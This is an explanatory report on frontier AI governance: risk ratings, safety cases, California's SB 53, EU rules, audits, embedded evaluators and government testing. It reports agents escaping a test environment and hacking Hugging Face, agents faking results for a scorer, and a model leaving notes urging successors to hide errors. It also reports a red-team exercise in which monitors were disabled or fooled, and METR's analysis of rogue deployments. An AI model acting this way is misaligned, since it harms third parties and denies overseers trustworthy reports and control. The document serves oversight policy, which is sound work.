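"Cannot rule out" refers to missing evidence and is easily misread. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that Astra had "hit" the threshold, which OpenAI had not yet claimed. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

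The release did not break the framework, which requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model rated Critical but lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. Much of the best public evidence for the rating came only in December, when Astra succeeded on AISI's hardened network. AISI had told the model only the objective, so the result comes close to meeting part of OpenAI's definition of Critical. If OpenAI had waited for evidence this strong before assigning the rating, it would have spent three months treating Astra as less dangerous than it probably was.

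If developers apply a precautionary rating whenever they are unsure, readers can't tell from the rating whether a model has a demonstrated ability or hasn't been tested well enough. Developers can fix this by stating in the card which of the two applies.

### Safety cases

A threshold rating indicates how much protection a model needs, and a safety case is an argument that the protection is enough. The developer starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not significantly help anyone make a known biological weapon", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence and assumptions for each. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: the model cannot do the harm, outside controls would stop it, the model can be trusted not to try, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

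For a weak model, it is enough for the developer to argue that the model can't do the dangerous task. Once the developer treats a capability threshold as reached, it needs a different argument, usually that its controls work. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 100 harmful requests and a separate check on accounts misses 1 in 10. Together they let through 1 in 1,000, but only if the two failures are unrelated. If every disguised request that gets past the filter also gets past the account check, they let through 1 in 100. A developer can report both error rates in a system card and leave readers to multiply them, but in a good safety case it has to state and defend the assumption that the failures are independent.

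OpenAI committed to safety cases in autumn 2026. Older industries have used them for decades, with mixed results. British offshore oil operators have had to write them since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. But a safety case had also been written for the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14. A later review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that it had become a paperwork exercise, because the people writing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI developer that writes its safety case after choosing a release date would be under similar pressure to conclude that its system is safe.

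### Scoring disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as their training data sources, the computing power they used and how people use the model. Thirteen companies averaged 41 points. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. The average fell from 58 in 2024, partly because the indicators became tougher and new companies were added, so the drop overstates how much more secretive individual companies became.

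The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, tries to grade safety itself in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Grades ran from C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI to D− for Alibaba Cloud, with an average between C and D. The top three companies had improved a little since July. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of highly capable AI.

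Anthropic and OpenAI, joint first on safety, scored only 46 and 35 on transparency. The two indexes measure different things, and a company can do well on transparency by publishing bad news. For example, OpenAI was transparent about a worrying model when it disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. IBM's transparency score of 95 indicates that outsiders can find out a lot about its models, which are also much less capable than Astra. A safe company could also be secretive, but outsiders would then have little reason to believe it was safe.

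Both editions came out just before the first American law on the subject took effect, so neither can show whether the law made companies more open.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

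These large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* lists its required contents, including how the company governs itself, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, a developer must publish a transparency report on what the model is for and how its use is restricted. Large developers must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A system card can serve as the transparency report, so the law now requires part of what developers were already publishing voluntarily.

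Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports, which the public can also submit.

According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to have the law's heavier duties. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance,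 so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

A November 2026 study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is more hopeful. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. They see the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it produces information that later laws can use. Much depends on choices that California makes early on, such as which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incoming incident reports. (Some contributors to the study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports.)

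So far California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. The state can punish a lie if it discovers one, but it has no routine way to do so. The study recommends a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. California has since passed laws on independent verifiers and auditors, and in November the governor's advisers proposed mandatory outside checks.

### New York and the European Union

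AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with laws of this type: California, New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Kwon and Casper describe it, the act resembles SB 53 but requires developers to register. Registration helps regulators know whom to ask, but it identifies only the companies, not their internal models. The act also lacks California's whistleblower protections.

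The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?*. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and, when a model goes on the market, a detailed model report.

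| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Main public documents | Safety framework, transparency report for each model | Safety framework | Summary of training data |
| Main documents for officials | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, registration | Technical documentation, safety framework, model report |
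| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

European officials therefore receive much more about each model than Californian officials do, but most of it stays confidential. The Commission can also test models itself. A developer must update its model report when the model's abilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper point out that the developer decides which changes are material.

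### Why the breach was not reportable

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while SB 53 was in force, but Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the breach serious enough to meet the law's reporting threshold. The reason lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident". A bill analysis by the California State Assembly lists four types:

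- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this. The enacted law adds that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

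Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face breach, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the breach fell outside the law because the definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk from conduct outside an evaluation.

It is debatable whether the deception clause applies. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because OpenAI was using the exercise to measure hacking ability, not to tempt agents into deceiving the company. But a prosecutor would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. The falsifications that investigators found were aimed at an automated scorer, which may not count as deceiving OpenAI. A company's lawyers could easily conclude that it had nothing to report.

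A duty to report the breach itself would have changed little. The 15-day reporting period starts at discovery, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to report, but it told the public on 21 July.

If the laws had covered an agent escaping its test environment, and the deadlines had run from the earlier security alert of 27 June, a report to California would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. Even the New York report would have helped only if the official reading it had understood more from the alert than OpenAI's own staff did.

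The European code comes closer to covering such cases. It counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents and requires developers to report them within five days. Kwon and Casper note that the code's reporting duties apply throughout a model's life. It is less clear how those duties apply to a research model that was never meant for sale.

In August OpenAI asked California for a tougher law, after lobbying against SB 53 the year before. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which is almost exactly what happened in the Hugging Face breach. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*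 (2026) announces a report that recommends wider incident reporting, among many other measures. The legislature would still have to adopt these proposals.

A definition of a near miss can also be too broad. Anthropic's monitoring software blocked about 21,000 decisions by its agents in August. If each one had to be reported, officials would receive many reports of minor errors, such as an agent trying to open the wrong folder. A workable rule might cover any case where a model reaches a system outside its permitted environment, whether or not it does damage there. That rule would have covered the message boards at OpenAI but probably few of Anthropic's blocked decisions.

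### Models that stay inside the company

Most copies of the model that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a research project, so no system card was due. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the European code. The framework applies its risk assessment to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks from models that get around oversight. SB 53 requires companies to consider catastrophic risk when they decide to use a model extensively inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that it doesn't define "extensively".

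Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that would make the confidential summaries much more useful. They ask developers to disclose:

- how an internal model is related to the public ones, and how it scores on a few public tests of AI research ability
- what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to it
- which tasks it does, and whether it usually works unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days
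- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- how the company has tried to defeat its own monitoring, and what the model is forbidden to do
- roughly how many employees can use it.

Several of these are single numbers that a company could track over time. If the share of training changes that a human reviews fell from 80% to 20% in six months, a regulator would have a reason to ask questions, even without understanding the code. Charnock and colleagues suggest new test scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The European code already has a similar requirement that a model report describe how the model has been used to develop other models. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market, and by then the company may be using its successor to develop other models.

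### The case against disclosing more

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Charnock and colleagues accept that the share of computing power a company gives to internal models could reveal its research strategy, and that news of a big shift towards automated research might push competitors to move faster. Published details of how a model is monitored could help attackers evade the safeguards, and could also help a misaligned model that came across them.

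For most of this information, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the public a summary, perhaps after a delay, and giving auditors and regulators the details in confidence. SB 53 works partly this way. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must justify the redactions. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the summaries on internal use to staff who need to see them.

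Confidential disclosure to a regulator answers the objection about competitors better than the one about security, because a government office that holds confidential files on every leading developer is a target for attackers. It also doesn't spare developers embarrassment. A company whose agents work for days without supervision may not want a regulator to know. Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality can't remove that risk, but argue that developers are better off finding such problems early. A regulator has even more reason to want information that a company is embarrassed to share.

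Another objection is cost. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards for training and testing caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, doubts that competitors could absorb such costs as easily, so stricter rules might protect OpenAI's lead. This is a fair objection to compulsory monitoring, which OpenAI asked for, but a much weaker one to disclosure. A company that already measures its agents' work can report the number at little extra cost, and SB 53's heavier duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

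The strongest objection is that companies will fill in the forms and change nothing. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement. That result depends on the choice of principles, but the law does give large developers a reason to make vague commitments. It holds them to what their own frameworks promise, and a promise to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a specific one.

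Reason Foundation prefers to keep the law narrow, because detailed technical rules would leave less room for experiment. AEI also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start while the technology changes faster than rules can. Regulators could ask every developer for the same few figures and let each company choose its own safeguards. This would preserve room for experiment and make it harder to submit forms that contain no useful information. California has not done this so far. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish summaries of the incident reports it receives, without the developers' names. Other companies may learn from these that a type of failure has occurred, though the public won't be able to tell whose model was responsible.

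## Independent audits and evaluators inside companies

California has no routine check on developers' statements, and audits could supply one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous check in which outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The definition requires that auditors have deep, secure access to non-public information and base their work on it.

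### What an audit adds to a test

Outside groups have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists areas they covered for GPT-5, including scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. These groups measured what a model did. An auditor would also check whether safeguards work as described, how well the developer protects the model's weights from theft, and how its leaders decide a model is safe enough to release.

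Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because even an unreleased model can do damage.

Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can vouch mainly for a single system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they set as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to run an audit at AAL-3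 or AAL-4, so even a good audit today can't rule out such deception.

On the day the paper came out, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit to promote such audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Several of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI developers and would gain from more demand for audits.

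### Why testing the finished model is not enough

If a developer penalises a model for visible cheating during training, the model may learn either to stop cheating or to cheat only where it won't be seen. In both cases, the finished model could give the same answers on a test. An evaluator has a better chance of telling which happened if they can question checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, and read what the training rewarded.

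Apollo Research calls this work a training-run assessment. The assessors look at the checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that testing only the final version will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it plans to offer these assessments, but there is evidence that training records can reveal problems. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI disclosed this itself, and an outsider who saw only the released model would probably never have learned of it.

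A test before release also comes too late for risks from internal use. Transformer points out that a model that helps write research code could quietly sabotage the work by altering some numbers or burying an inconvenient result. The damage would be in the next model, and testing the first one more carefully before its release would not undo it.

### METR's risk report on four companies

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which the nonprofit METR published in May 2026, is the nearest thing so far to an industry-wide audit of internal use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI agents. METR examined whether those agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge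 or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR found that AI agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

The evidence on motive included 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Most of this evidence fits a motive of finishing the task or appearing to have finished it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits for this reason. METR knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

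A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, whereas METR found that the most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. If the monitors had been able to read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. Monitoring therefore depends on models continuing to reason in readable text.

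METR concluded that agents in early 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months. The attack on Hugging Face in July fits the finding fairly well, although OpenAI itself had started the agents involved. OpenAI's staff took weeks to understand what the agents were doing, but could shut them down once they knew.

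The four companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact their own non-public information, and METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

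The most troubling term allowed any company to withdraw without METR disclosing it. If a fifth company had joined and then left because the results looked bad, the published report would have been the same. The report is good evidence about the companies that stayed, but it does not show whether others joined and withdrew.

### How much does an auditor need?

Auditors usually ask for deeper access to the model, and companies usually resist. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested how useful that access is compared with data and computing power, which a company could also provide.

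The researchers trained small neural networks to carry out three audits in place of a human auditor. They varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and its size, which was a proxy for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times and measured how well each did. Combinations that do equally well form a curve that shows how much of one resource can replace another.

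The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

Suppose a model approves loans for 70% of one group and 60% of another, a gap of 10 percentage points. An auditor can estimate the gap from the model's answers alone, given enough of them. By the standard formula, an estimate from four yes-or-no answers, two for each group, can have a standard error as high as 50 points. With 100 answers, the maximum is 10 points. In the experiment, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 points when the auditing network was reasonably large. A larger network cut it by 2 to 10 points, and seeing inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

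The second audit tried to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by its chance of ranking a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 however much data it had, because either answer looks plausible. An auditor with full access scored about 0.69, averaged over all amounts of data and computing.

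In the third audit, the network had to detect lies told by four language models that anyone can download, with up to 72 billion weights. The score works the same way as in the second audit:

| Transcripts | Without the model's internals | With one internal layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In the first audit, giving the auditor thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for withholding the model's activations, and layers beyond the one nearest the output added very little. A company that refuses to share activations could therefore offer its auditors far more transcripts, and one that agrees might need to share only the layer nearest the output. Neither arrangement would work for the second audit, in which no amount of data helped an auditor who saw only answers, and the layer nearest the input added useful information. A law that set one level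 of access for all audits would require too much for some and too little for others.

The exact exchange rates shouldn't be applied to a model like GPT-6 Astra, because the models in the first two audits were tiny classifiers with fewer than 900 parameters each, and the lies in the third came mostly from models told to deceive. When the networks were tested on types of lie they had not been trained on, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data often lowered it. The experiment also left out documents and interviews with staff, which have caused much of the argument over access at OpenAI.

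### The promise of "employee-like" access

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access to its staff, models and records. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded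 evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has not settled on standards for access, reporting and funding.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi quotes many of the terms, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes each organisation's task.

| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Access | Publication | Redaction |
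|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Agreed models and periods, checkpoints, training data and records, approved staff | Two reports | OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still under discussion | Not reported | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI's review | Confidential information |
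| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, tests and results, safety case documents, approved staff | Findings, but not results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
| Goodfire | Using interpretability to monitor and debug training | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings as work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |

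METR can choose its own priorities within the selected run, and its work could show whether OpenAI's tests and monitors missed something in that run. Transluce will examine the tests themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, would call this a confirmatory assessment because it checks a developer's own work and whether the conclusions follow.

Critics replied that none of this resembles an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to staff, and that none could read employees' Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation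 with an unapproved employee who contacts them.

The agreements also fall short of what METR asked for. In October it proposed that outside researchers ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than that proposal.

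OpenAI responds that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true, and four months with training records is far more than the six days that investigators had after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI is defending a different arrangement from the one Altman promised. People often learn that something is wrong through unplanned conversations, which employees can have and assessors mostly can't.

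Thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but makes the more basic criticism that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though many outsiders want an auditor mainly for that purpose.

### Three dismissals

Before the announcement, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the investigators.

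The company's reported reason is that the researchers had shared information improperly in an outside collaboration on safety. The researchers say OpenAI was retreating from its promise. Korbak called Altman's message an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and getting no good answer from colleagues when asking why the auditors had to negotiate for something Altman had already promised.

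Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have enforced a genuine confidentiality rule against people who thought it was being used to keep auditors out. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the dismissals were fair. Whatever the reason for them, employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor now have a strong reason to say less, which makes the approved list and the lack of Slack access matter more.

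### What may be published

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property.

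These terms let a company hide a great deal of evidence, but make it harder to hide that something is missing. By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed one part of the company's August report for METR. A company with such a veto can suppress an unfavourable review without anyone outside knowing that it existed. In this case Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, though they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had agreed the terms of this review before it announced its plans for embedded evaluators, and METR expects later work to have different ones.

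METR's October assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, so readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Some redactions protect secrets, but only the assessor and the company know whether a particular deletion was made for that reason or just to avoid embarrassment.

### Who pays, and who does the work

An auditor that needs a company's money or goodwill has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. Accenture can probably supply many more people than a nonprofit can, but it also has more to lose from a damning report because it does other business with Anthropic.

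Goodfire's position is even more awkward. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, citing The Information, reports that a senior OpenAI manager had proposed buying Goodfire that summer for more than $5 billion, four times its February valuation. The deal fell through because Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's new role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for the work. The work may still make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as an audit.

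Nonprofits have subtler conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms* bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on an evaluation of it. Such a rule excludes a researcher who owns shares, but it doesn't address an organisation's need for the same company's permission for its next project. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry, and an urgent search for ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit.

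Independent auditing would be easier if there were more auditors. In 2026 METR wrote the four-company risk report, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack and took on an investigation of Anthropic's incidents. It has also agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run. If METR fell out with one of the leading developers, few organisations could take over the work. Tom's Guide repeats an estimate from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on building artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus on its safety. Such counts depend heavily on definitions, but a shortage of people qualified to inspect a training run is plausible, because the companies they would inspect also want to hire them.

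### Laws, bills and an accord

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual audits from 2028. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as security practices and how leaders make decisions. Models can change greatly within a year, so Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring for them, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and audit findings that expire when the assumptions behind them are no longer true.

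California's new laws on independent verifiers and auditors are SB 813 and AB 1405. An early version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about them. Registration could make it easier to find a competent auditor, but it doesn't require developers to hire one.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill before Congress, would impose audit requirements on frontier AI companies nationwide. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Goyal and colleagues point out that laws already require audits or related assessments in narrower fields. New York City, for example, requires them for automated hiring tools.

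The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, commits the companies to using independent external auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which sets no minimum for what auditors see or publish. This commitment is therefore much easier to keep than Altman's promise of an employee's access.

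Governments can also encourage audits without requiring them of every developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of selling AI to public bodies, especially in health and defence.

### What financial auditors have behind them

Companies also pay their financial auditors, sometimes with terrible results. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work and can punish them. American rules on auditor independence prohibit most direct business relationships between an auditor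 and its client, so a joint business group like Accenture's with Anthropic would probably disqualify a financial auditor.

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed standards that the company didn't write, while an AI auditor often has only the developer's own safety framework to work from. American companies listed on a stock exchange also can't skip a year's audit or quietly withdraw when it starts to go badly, as the companies in METR's pilot could.

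Financial audits are in one respect less open than what Apollo has negotiated, because the auditor publishes only a short opinion and investors never see most of the evidence behind it. They can accept this partly because the PCAOB can inspect the auditor's files and they can sometimes sue a careless auditor. Nobody has comparable powers over the evaluators inside AI companies, so what those evaluators are allowed to publish matters much more. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, similar to the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

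Audits would still not catch everything. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before the company admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion in its books probably did not exist. An auditor can ask a bank to confirm that a company's money is there, but no outside party can similarly confirm many claims about a frontier model, such as that it has no hidden aims. The tests that might settle such claims are still being developed.

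## Government evaluation institutes and regulators' powers

Governments can test models themselves instead of relying on auditors the companies choose. Britain has a research institute that developers work with voluntarily. The United States has a small testing centre tied to its security agencies, and the European Union has a regulator with the legal power to demand access.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
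|---|---|---|---|
| Began | November 2023 | Announced November 2023 | Early 2024 |
| Budget | Roughly $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small, with recent departures | More than 140 planned, only some of them working on safety |
| Access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal right to documents and models on the EU market |
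| Publishes | Many of its results | Reports, until it stopped in 2026 | Guidance; most files on models stay confidential |
| Mainly informs | Ministers, the NCSC, developers | Commerce Department, security agencies, White House | The Commission |
| Can block a model | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the American institute's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. The United States, where most leading developers are based, therefore spends far less on testing their models than Britain, which has no leading developer of its own.

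### How AISI tests a model before release

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal right to see any model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote after its first year of testing, describes how it works with developers that agree to take part.

AISI first looks for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide. Before getting access to a model, staff write the tests, the scoring rules and a draft report that includes the kinds of claims they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers review these. The preparation saves time when a release is close and serves the same purpose as registering a trial's outcome measures in advance. Staff settle the exact prompts and tools later, because they can tune them only once they have the model.

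Each company and each pre-release test gets a code name, and only staff on a named list can see the details. AISI wants access to both the version of the model that customers will get and a helpful-only version. It also wants to switch safeguards off, train the model further, and see the developer's own results to check its tests against them.

Testing gets more intensive if early results are worrying. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they show a jump in a dangerous ability, staff spend another week or two adapting prompts by hand and devising new attacks on the safeguards. The most serious cases call for several weeks of work by outside specialists and sometimes an uplift trial.

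AISI described these stages as an ideal, and developers haven't always left time for them. It had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, enough time to run automated tests but little else. As one solution, AISI has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, though nobody has settled how similar the two must be.

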